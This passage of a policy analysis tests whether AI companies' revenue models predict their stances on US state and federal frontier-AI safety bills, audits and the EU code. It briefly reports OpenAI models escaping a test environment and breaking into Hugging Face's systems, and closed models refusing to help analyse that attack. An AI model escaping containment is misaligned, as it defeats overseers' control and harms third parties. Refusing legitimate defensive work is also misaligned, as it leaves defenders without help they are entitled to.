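Most of these companies sell something that becomes more valuable when models are cheap. Amazon sells both Claude and open-weight models through Bedrock, so it benefits from a wide selection. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose models prompted the debate, did not sign a letter about American leadership.

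OpenAI's signature is the hardest to explain by revenue. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the company as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But OpenAI also publishes some weights, and signing committed it to little because the letter took no position on mandatory testing, liability or any particular bill. Google also mostly sells access to closed models, but it has a cloud business and releases smaller open models.

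Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Amodei replied on July 27, in a statement published by Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using them would protect US developers from competition, but said it would not stop criminals. He asked instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. A closed developer guided only by revenue would have had reason to welcome the ban, though mandatory testing could also slow its open competitors.

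### Entrenched rivals or nobody to hold responsible

Open developers and their supporters argue that strict rules would protect closed rivals in the name of safety. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has made this charge of regulatory capture. The letter's signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. An incident from the same month gives this argument some support. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models it could run itself.

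Critics reply that an exemption for open models can leave nobody answerable. Suppose a stranger removes K3's safeguards and posts the result anonymously, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. Moonshot could argue that it neither made the modified version nor knew about it. The hospital may never find the person who made it, and if the criminals ran the model on their own machines, no hosting company was involved. The letter's signatories concede that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse", but answer that defenders need comparable models. Amodei doubts that this argument holds in biology, where an attacker might work quickly while a defense takes years.

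Both complaints are reasonable, but they apply to different rules. The charge of entrenchment is strong against a duty to shut down every copy, because closed developers could meet it easily and open developers would be forced out of the market. It is much weaker against tests before release, which both kinds of developer can run. A law could also assign each duty to whoever controls the model at that stage. The developer would test the model before release, hosts would watch for misuse, and anyone who removed safeguards would be responsible for the result. That would still leave out people who run a modified model privately.

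### What to expect from an open-weight developer

These predictions separate companies by what they sell alongside the weights. "Narrow" again means supporting the aim but asking for weaker terms.

| Rule | Sells hosting (Alibaba, Mistral) | Sells licenses to hosts (Moonshot) | Sells chips (Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Incident reports | Narrow to known incidents | Narrow to known incidents and licensed hosts | Accept |
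| Independent audit before release | Narrow to the most capable models | Narrow to the most capable models | Accept if it is quick |
| Liability for modified versions | Fight | Fight | Fight |
| Duty to monitor or shut down every copy | Fight | Fight | Fight |
| Exemption only for models with no license fees | Support | Fight or ignore | Little interest |
| Duty to publish weights | Fight | Fight | Support, or stay silent |
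| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Seek | Seek if it sells in the US | Seek |

Federal preemption of state rules should matter more to open developers than to most others. A closed developer can refuse to serve one state, but nobody can keep a downloadable file out of it, so the strictest state's rules could determine whether an open developer releases a model at all.

It would count against these predictions if Mistral or Alibaba supported liability for derivatives they did not make, or if Nvidia asked for limits on the release of capable weights. Giving up license fees to qualify for the EU exemption would suggest that Moonshot values legal status more than its revenue model implies. The clearest test will be a bill that requires the same safety tests for open and closed models and imposes no duties on developers after release. If an open developer opposes such a bill, even one that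 exempts small companies, its inability to control released weights cannot explain its opposition.

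## Checking the predictions against positions on actual bills

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts proposed bills on catastrophic AI risk. The mildest called for companies to publish a safety policy, and the strictest called for outsiders to test their models about three times a year. The largest developers took positions on most of these bills, so predictions based on their revenue models can be checked. A prediction counts as right if the company took the expected side, wrong if it took the opposite side, and unclear if its position was mixed or its revenue model gave it reasons to take either side.

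### SB 1047 and the changes that moved Anthropic

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in early 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an independent auditor every year and keep the ability to shut down any copy they controlled. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The fine for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the fine for later ones 30%. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the first fine could have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

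OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21, mainly because it came from a state. OpenAI wanted federal rules "rather than a patchwork of state laws" and argued that federal agencies were better able to manage chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It also warned that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California. It thought states should work on problems such as biased hiring and deepfakes. The letter does not specifically object to audits, shutdowns or lawsuits, the parts of the bill that would have cost a consumer company most. OpenAI opposed the bill, as predicted, but the reasons it gave are not evidence that revenue was the cause.

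Google and Meta also sent objections to Wiener. Meta warned that the bill would make California a poor place to develop AI. The bill posed a particular problem for Meta because the company released model weights, and the original developer would have remained responsible for a modified version unless someone else had spent at least $10 million on the modification. Legislators had already limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, so a developer that released its weights could have met that requirement.

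Anthropic's position on California's SB 1047 changed as legislators amended the bill. In July 2024 it told Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that it would support the bill only with amendments. It opposed punishing companies for inadequate precautions before any harm had happened, and proposed that courts instead consider the quality of a company's safety plan after a disaster. It also asked legislators to drop a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In August they removed the division and barred the attorney general from seeking fines unless a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain of this and parts of the bill still seemed concerning or ambiguous to him.

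Anthropic's position only partly matches the prediction for an API seller. It resisted early enforcement, as predicted, but its alternative relied more on liability to the public, which an API seller would be expected to avoid. Its revenue was far smaller in 2024, so it had much less to lose in court than it does now.

Elon Musk's support for the bill is harder to explain by revenue. His company xAI was young, offered its Grok chatbot to paying users of the social network X, and would probably have had to comply. Musk called the bill "a tough call" but said California should probably pass it, citing his two decades of arguing for AI regulation. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether companies deployed the model in high-risk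 settings.

### Lighter bills in California and New York

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the idea of a safety plan but left out the ban on risky releases. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened it further after lobbying by the tech industry. They removed the audit, cut the maximum fine, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also let companies send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models used only internally, instead of publishing them.

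Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it. By then the bill required little that was new. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of it codifies what major companies already claim to do. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its endorsement. Because that reason helped shape the prediction for API sellers, SB 53 is a weak test of that prediction.

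OpenAI's position on SB 53 is difficult to classify. In 2025 it saw some good in the bill but didn't endorse it, yet Constantin counts the company as an opponent. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. By then its models had broken into Hugging Face and its income had shifted towards businesses. The break-in explains the change more directly than the shift in income does.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, worried at the time that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. OpenAI pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to match California's law rather than go beyond it, Terms.Law (2026) reports.

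Hochul signed a much lighter version in December, without the release ban or the audit requirement. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, negotiators had quietly removed the audit requirement after months of heavy industry influence. Developers must now describe how they use outside assessors, but *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* points out that the law does not require them to use any. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed law and asked Congress for a national one.

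Support for all three bills grew as they required less. Anthropic moved towards SB 1047 after legislators limited early enforcement, endorsed SB 53 after it had lost its audit requirement, and welcomed a version of the RAISE Act without the release ban. OpenAI went from opposing a state law on catastrophic risk to promoting several. A company's endorsement of the final text is therefore weak evidence of what it would have accepted in the first draft.

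### Illinois: a liability shield and a yearly audit

In 2026, Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm. OpenAI backed the bill, as might be expected of a company with a large public audience and many lawsuits. Suppose a developer faced a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $20 billion judgment. The shield would save it an average of $20 million a year, four times the illustrative $5 million cost of a safety policy.

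Anthropic opposed the liability shield in SB 3444, and Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois* reports that the company worked behind the scenes to change or kill the bill. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of US state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, later described the company's support for it as an oversight, according to ClawdBytes' *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* (2026).

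Both companies endorsed the other bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require third-party audits of large frontier developers. An outside auditor must check every year whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety framework. Ann O'Leary, a vice president at OpenAI, set out the details in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*. Auditors need technical expertise and cannot have financial conflicts or receive pay that depends on the result. The state sees their findings, and the public gets a summary. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

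The audit checks whether a company follows its own policy, so a company with a modest policy has less to prove. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* infers from the two endorsements that frontier companies don't expect the law to be onerous. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, still considers it an improvement on a system in which "AI companies grade their own homework". He expects the four big accounting firms to do most of the audits.

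Three trade associations, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 315. They argued that it was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. OpenAI endorsed the bill in May, before its models broke into Hugging Face, so embarrassment over that incident cannot explain the endorsement.

By then OpenAI had adopted a broader strategy, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism" in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026). With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would persuade large states to pass matching laws that together would work like a national one. This would reduce the cost of complying with separate rules, the problem OpenAI had raised about SB 1047.

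AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. For a company that already publishes most of this material, the extra cost is small in all three states, though only Illinois also requires an audit.

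On September 9, Newsom signed two bills that prepare California for more AI auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both, according to Xinhua. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. This objection is close to the prediction that companies selling to businesses will want one audit that satisfies several governments.

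### Massachusetts: outside evaluations every four months

The Massachusetts proposal is the most informative test because it would have outsiders judge the models themselves. An earlier, milder committee draft, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 2630*, had the same title as California's SB 53. In July 2026 the state Senate put AI rules into a large economic development bill and added independent reviews through Amendment 471, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026).

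The amendment in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require large frontier developers to publish a report on their models' catastrophic risks and update it every 180 days. The report would also cover models that a company uses only internally if they are materially more capable than anything it has released. An auditor would check compliance once a year, much as in Illinois.

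An outside evaluator would also independently assess each type of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. Evaluators could question the company and would have access to its most capable models and unredacted documents, although the company could require them to work on its premises. They would have to consider whether the models could automate AI research. They would also say whether they disagreed with the company's view of the risks, and publish a redacted version of their report within 30 days of delivering it.

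The proposal applies to AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $3 million, according to CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026). A developer could choose and pay its evaluator, but the payment could not depend on the findings.

Anthropic supports the Massachusetts proposal and calls it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). OpenAI and Google oppose it. OpenAI wrote to Senator Barry Finegold and the committee negotiating the final bill on August 18 and 19, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois. OpenAI's head of US state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. Google objects that no testing standards exist yet, so companies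 could not know whether they had complied (Shopifreaks, 2026, *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*).

OpenAI had made this distinction before the Senate voted. In his July 15 essay *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed independent audits among the elements that states should share, but opposed having states conduct "highly technical reviews that are better handled by federal experts". OpenAI had made almost the same argument about SB 1047 two years earlier.

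Google's objection has some support in the text. The first evaluations could be due from January 1, 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the act takes effect to develop a plan that includes standards for evaluators. Companies might go through several evaluations before the state decided who was qualified to do them. The same amendment would let the attorney general arrange public or pooled funding for evaluators, so it does address the problem, though late.

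OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would slow the release of models that defend against cyberattacks. But the amendment sets evaluations by the calendar and does not make a release wait for one, and Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Delay is more likely if the evaluations occupy the specialists who prepare a release, or if a company holds a model back because it fears a critical public report. A delay would cost more than the evaluators' fees. Three evaluations a year at $4 million each would cost $12 million, or about 0.02% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. If a new model would have raised OpenAI's sales by a tenth, a one-week delay would cost about $96 million.

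The House passed its version by 148 votes to 2 without any rules for frontier AI, so negotiators from both chambers have to decide whether to keep the Senate's provisions. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the bill was still stuck in those talks on December 3. It will expire if the chambers do not agree on a final version by January 5, 2027.

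### The EU code of practice and two voluntary proposals

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it meets its binding duties under the AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and normally calls for outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

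OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole of the EU's AI code of practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. By signing, Google had accepted some outside evaluation in Europe before it raised the lack of testing standards in Massachusetts. The European version was easier to accept because companies send their full safety reports to the regulator and publish summaries only where necessary.

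A promise with no legal duty behind it burdens a company even less. On November 9, 2026, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside six countries. Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI could therefore promise outside testing in Paris while opposing a Massachusetts law that would require it on a schedule.

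Later that month, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

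Neither company has yet accepted a specific limit, so these statements can't show how much revenue either would give up.

### How well revenue predicted the positions

The table leaves out the Paris Call and the capability limits. It lists each company's main source of income when it took the position. OpenAI counts as a company that sells mainly to businesses only for Massachusetts, because businesses supplied most of its revenue by August 2026. The last two rows test the predictions for open-weight developers.

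| Company | Main revenue at the time | Measure | Position | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumer subscriptions | SB 1047 | Opposed | Right |
| OpenAI | Consumer subscriptions | EU code | Signed | Right |
| OpenAI | Consumer subscriptions | SB 53 | Saw some good, did not endorse | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Consumer subscriptions | RAISE Act as signed | Welcomed | Right |
| OpenAI | Consumer subscriptions, with business close behind | Illinois SB 3444 | Backed, later called this an oversight | Right |
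| OpenAI | Consumer subscriptions, with business close behind | Illinois SB 315 | Endorsed | Wrong |
| Google | Advertising | SB 1047 | Objected | Right |
| Google | Advertising | EU code | Signed | Right |
| Google | Advertising | Massachusetts | Opposed | Right |
| Meta | Advertising | EU code | Refused | Wrong |
| Meta | Advertising | SB 53 | Saw some good, did not endorse | Unclear |
| xAI | Consumer subscriptions | SB 1047 | Musk supported | Wrong |
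| xAI | Consumer subscriptions | EU code | Signed the safety chapter | Right |
| OpenAI | Business sales | Massachusetts | Opposed | Right |
| Anthropic | Business sales | SB 1047 | Sought changes, then leaned towards support | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Business sales | EU code | Signed | Right |
| Anthropic | Business sales | SB 53 | Endorsed | Right |
| Anthropic | Business sales | RAISE Act as signed | Welcomed | Right |
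| Anthropic | Business sales | Illinois SB 3444 | Opposed | Wrong |
| Anthropic | Business sales | Illinois SB 315 | Endorsed | Right |
| Anthropic | Business sales | Massachusetts | Supported | Wrong |
| Meta | Advertising, with free model weights | SB 1047 | Objected | Right |
| Mistral | Business sales, with open weights | EU code | Signed | Right |

Of the 23 predictions, 15 are right, five are wrong and three are unclear. For consumer and advertising companies, eight are right, three are wrong and two are unclear. For companies that sell to businesses, five are right, two are wrong and one is unclear. Both predictions for open-weight developers are right, although two cases are too few to mean much.

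The total makes revenue look like a better predictor than it is. Someone who knew nothing about revenue could guess that every company would accept SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code, welcome a liability shield, and oppose the three stricter measures. That guess would get 14 of the 23 right. The revenue-based predictions do better in only one case, Anthropic's endorsement of the Illinois audit.

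OpenAI's support for the same audit contradicts the prediction that a consumer company will accept only infrequent, confidential audits. OpenAI endorsed a yearly audit with a public summary and later urged Massachusetts to adopt it too. This position better fits the prediction for a company that sells mainly to businesses, which OpenAI was close to becoming. The audit also suited OpenAI's plan for states to adopt matching laws, and it checks only whether a company keeps its own promises.

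Meta's refusal to sign the EU code may have been partly commercial. It sold little direct access to its models, so it had fewer business customers to reassure than Google, which sells cloud services across Europe. But signing would also have placed little burden on Meta, and the copyright chapter may have mattered more to it than the safety rules. The prediction covered only safety rules, so it left out this possible motive.

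Revenue doesn't explain Musk's support for SB 1047 well. A fixed cost would have taken a bigger share of xAI's small income than of its larger rivals' income, even though the bill might have burdened them too. His long record of calling for AI regulation is a better explanation, and it is consistent with xAI signing only the safety chapter of the EU code.

The predictions were wrong about Anthropic twice, both times because it supported more accountability than its revenue model implies. A cap on damages in return for oversight should appeal to a rich developer. But SB 3444 offered a shield from liability, and Fernandez objected that it removed accountability altogether. Nuclear operators, by contrast, had to carry insurance and pay damages up to a limit. Anthropic might still accept a bargain like theirs, so this miss is better evidence of its view of SB 3444 than of its view of caps in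 general.

The failed prediction in Massachusetts is more serious. An API seller should want one confidential audit that satisfies many governments, but Anthropic supported frequent public evaluations for a single state. Anthropic already publishes risk assessments of its new models, so the proposal may add less to its costs than to its rivals', which could give it an advantage, as the theory of raising rivals' costs suggests. But OpenAI also earned most of its money from businesses by then, and it opposed the same text. The two companies' sources of income were becoming more similar, yet they took opposite sides on the strictest proposal, so something other than who pays them probably caused the split.

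The predictions for government sellers remain untested because no company in the table earns most of its income from governments. OpenAI's preference for federal testers with access to classified systems resembles what the predictions would lead us to expect from such a company. But OpenAI was already arguing in 2024, a year before its Pentagon agreement, that these risks should be left to federal agencies, so the agreement can't be the original reason for its position.

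## Telling real support from stated support

OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed AI safety laws. But a company chooses which of its positions to publish, and it may ask legislators for something different in private. When a company's endorsements, proposed amendments, draft laws and campaign donations conflict, an outsider has to decide which best reflects its real position.

### Ranking the evidence

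Evidence helps show what a company wants if companies that want strict rules are much more likely, or much less likely, to produce it than companies that want weak ones. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to want strict or weak rules, and the company then announces that it supports sensible regulation. If 95% of companies that want strict rules would say this, and 80% of companies that want weak rules would too, the announcement raises the chance that the company wants strict rules only from 50% to 54%.

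Suppose the company instead asks a legislator to delete an audit requirement. If 10% of companies that want strict rules would do this, and 60% of companies that want weak ones, the chance that this company wants strict rules falls from 50% to 14%. These percentages are invented, but they show why one specific request can be stronger evidence than many speeches. More speeches by the same executive also add little to the first, because a company willing to give one would probably give the rest.

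The table lists the common kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What an outsider can learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | Very little about any particular rule | It costs nothing and commits the company to nothing |
| Endorsement of a finished bill | The company can live with the text | Legislators may already have removed what it disliked |
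| Request for specific amendments | Which clauses matter to the company | It may ask for more than it expects to get |
| Draft law | What the company would write itself | It may have written only what it thinks can pass |
| Money | The company will pay for a result | The donor may be an executive, or the recipient may work on other issues |

Spending is the strongest evidence of a company's position on a safety rule only when the company itself pays and the recipient works on that rule. Confidential documents are not necessarily more reliable evidence than public ones, because a company that writes to legislators in private is usually negotiating.

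### OpenAI's letter to California

In August 2025, while California legislators were still amending SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom about "harmonizing" state rules with others. Chris Lehane, its global affairs chief, recommended that the state treat a frontier developer as compliant if it signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency. Lehane didn't name SB 53, but the proposal would have applied to it.

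Lehane argued that duplicate rules waste effort and that federal testers have security expertise and access to sensitive information that a state lacks. Both points are reasonable. But OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code and already had a voluntary testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, so it would have satisfied California without doing anything new.

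The substitutes were also weaker than SB 53. The EU code requires companies to publish less. The federal center could test a model but not order a company to fix it, and OpenAI could leave the agreement. California also could not have enforced the EU code against a company that signed it and then broke it. In the expression F + vQ + pD, OpenAI's proposal would have reduced F, the fixed cost of the California law, to almost nothing.

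Legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 after OpenAI wrote the letter. Other companies and trade associations were also lobbying, so the timing does not show that the letter caused the change. The final law adopted a small part of the letter's proposal by letting the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

The letter is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted in 2025 than its public remarks that the bill had some merit. The letter also fits the prediction that a consumer company will seek a single set of rules that it already meets. OpenAI kept this preference as its income shifted towards businesses, and in June 2026 it published a proposal for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, threshold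 definitions and assessor institutions on which the rest of the plan depended.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which makes recommendations mainly for the US federal government. On October 16, Politico reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Both texts are now public, so anyone can check that statement by comparing them.

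*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page draft, with an empty findings section and penalty amounts in brackets or left blank. The bill would make the Department of Commerce the regulator and require developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days. The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, and includes a $500 million revenue test.

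Evaluators would register with Commerce. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it. Commerce could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, at first for 45 days.

The court could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A break-in like the one OpenAI's models carried out at Hugging Face would probably not be enough by itself. Commerce would have to show that the model was about to do something far worse.

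### Where the draft differs from the framework

The table compares the draft with the framework on the points that matter most to Anthropic's income. The last column gives a judgment of how the draft's version of each point would affect revenue compared with the framework's.

| Issue | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, September 2026 | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Standards, possible licensing, ratings and random assignment | Registration and self-certification | Helps |
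| Evaluators' pay | Government or pooled funding suggested | The developer may pay | Small |
| Grounds for blocking | Significant catastrophic risk, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Imminent risk above the threshold | Helps most |
| Risks that can justify blocking | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research | The same, without automated research | Helps |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review of who is covered, with some rulemaking | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Helps in the short term |
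| State laws | Congress displaces them only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework | Congress displaces state rules on disclosure, evaluation, incident reports and suspensions | Helps |
| Liability | Compliance gives no immunity | State common-law liability remains | None |

The draft made imminent risk a condition for blocking a model at all. The framework had mentioned it only as a reason for emergency measures before a court ruled. The change is easy to miss because Anthropic had already suggested in June, as one of several options, that an agency might have to go to court.

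Suppose a developer gave its evaluator two days and a weak version of its model. Under the framework, the agency could seek to stop the developer from releasing further models until it allowed a proper evaluation. Under the draft, Commerce could not have a model blocked for that reason. It would need to prove that a disaster was imminent, which the poor evaluation would make harder.

The evaluator's opinion would also count for less under the draft. Under one option in the framework, the agency could act on an evaluator's finding of significant risk but not on its own assessment. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft requires Commerce to make its own case and has the court decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators.

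These clauses are worth more to Anthropic than the one on evaluators' pay. At its third-quarter pace of $184 million in sales a day, Anthropic would lose about $830 million from a 45-day hold on a new model that would have raised sales by a tenth. A 45-day withdrawal of a model that already supplied half its sales would cost about $4.1 billion. Two evaluations a year, at an illustrative $4 million each, would cost $8 million. If the stricter test for blocking cut the yearly chance of an $830 million hold from 5% to 1%, it would save the company an average of $33 million a year.

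Preemption would bring a smaller saving, but it would take away states' power to set rules for evaluators without giving that power to Commerce. The draft would also replace the Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every 120 days, which Anthropic publicly supports, with evaluations every 180 days.

Some clauses in the draft would cost Anthropic money. A company guided only by revenue would have asked for protection from lawsuits, and Anthropic did not. The draft's lower computing threshold covers more models than SB 53 does, although that could also burden Anthropic's competitors. Hashim also credits the draft with good security rules and with ways of handling models that escape containment or automate AI research.

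### The critics and the company's answer

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Trahan's office, only licensed organizations could assess very large developers. Anthropic's draft would not require auditors to be licensed, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

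Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected to the draft bill's instructions to judges. They would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it in use. Calvin also argued that the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would also bar any other agency or official from doing so.

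Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a public post quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework's ideas written as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like. He also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation in some way. If so, the preemption clause may partly reflect what Anthropic thinks Congress will accept.

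Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to the urgent orders available for dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that, under workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, and he thinks a regulator should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards.

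Cimino pointed out that the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds came from California law. Illinois uses the same figures in SB 315, according to the law firm Akerman. But those states use them to define the risks that developers must assess and report, while the draft uses them to determine when a court may stop a model, which gives a company much more protection.

Anthropic promised to revise the preemption language, which Cimino called "not precise enough". The revision is meant to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. He offered only further discussion on the burden of proof for blocking, even though that part of the draft has the most money at stake.

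Revenue may not be the only reason for these clauses. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk seven months earlier, and both Hashim and Mowshowitz think the company is trying to protect itself from the government. A rule that only one court can suspend a model makes sense for a company that has suffered from sudden orders by officials. The same rule would also protect billions of dollars in sales, so it is impossible to tell from the clause which concern mattered more.

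### What Amodei proposed afterwards

In September 2026, the month Anthropic last edited the draft, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models to give work on preventing risks time to keep up (Amodei, 2026). Cimino later said these ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into legislative language.

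Amodei returned to the subject a month after the leak. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out an early outline for legislation with five elements:

1. Requirements to assess risks.
2. Testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's.
4. Speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI.
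5. Rules on the pace of frontier development.

The last two would restrict development itself, so they could cost Anthropic far more than a safety report does. The cost could be lower if they also applied to its rivals.

Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators before any law requires it. This is stronger evidence of support than an essay because the company has to give outsiders real access, but the arrangement is voluntary and Anthropic can end it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The best test of the new principles would be a revised bill with a workable standard for blocking a model and a pace limit that binds Anthropic as well as its rivals.

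### Trade associations and their members

A company can oppose a bill through its trade association without signing anything itself. Three associations opposed SB 315, the Illinois audit law that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Google and Meta have long belonged to two of them, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Google also helps fund the third, the Chamber of Progress.

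An outsider can try to work out whose view an association represents by listing its members and funders, removing those that publicly took the other side, and checking whether a remaining member opposed a similar bill under its own name. In Illinois, the associations complained that standards were unsettled, and Google later made a similar objection to the Massachusetts evaluations. This makes it more likely that the associations were expressing Google's view in Illinois, but does not prove it.

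Membership in an association is weak evidence on its own that a company supports the association's position on safety standards. An association works on many subjects, and a company may disagree with one of its positions but stay a member for its other work. The association's public position may also be a compromise, or reflect the wishes of whichever member cared most.

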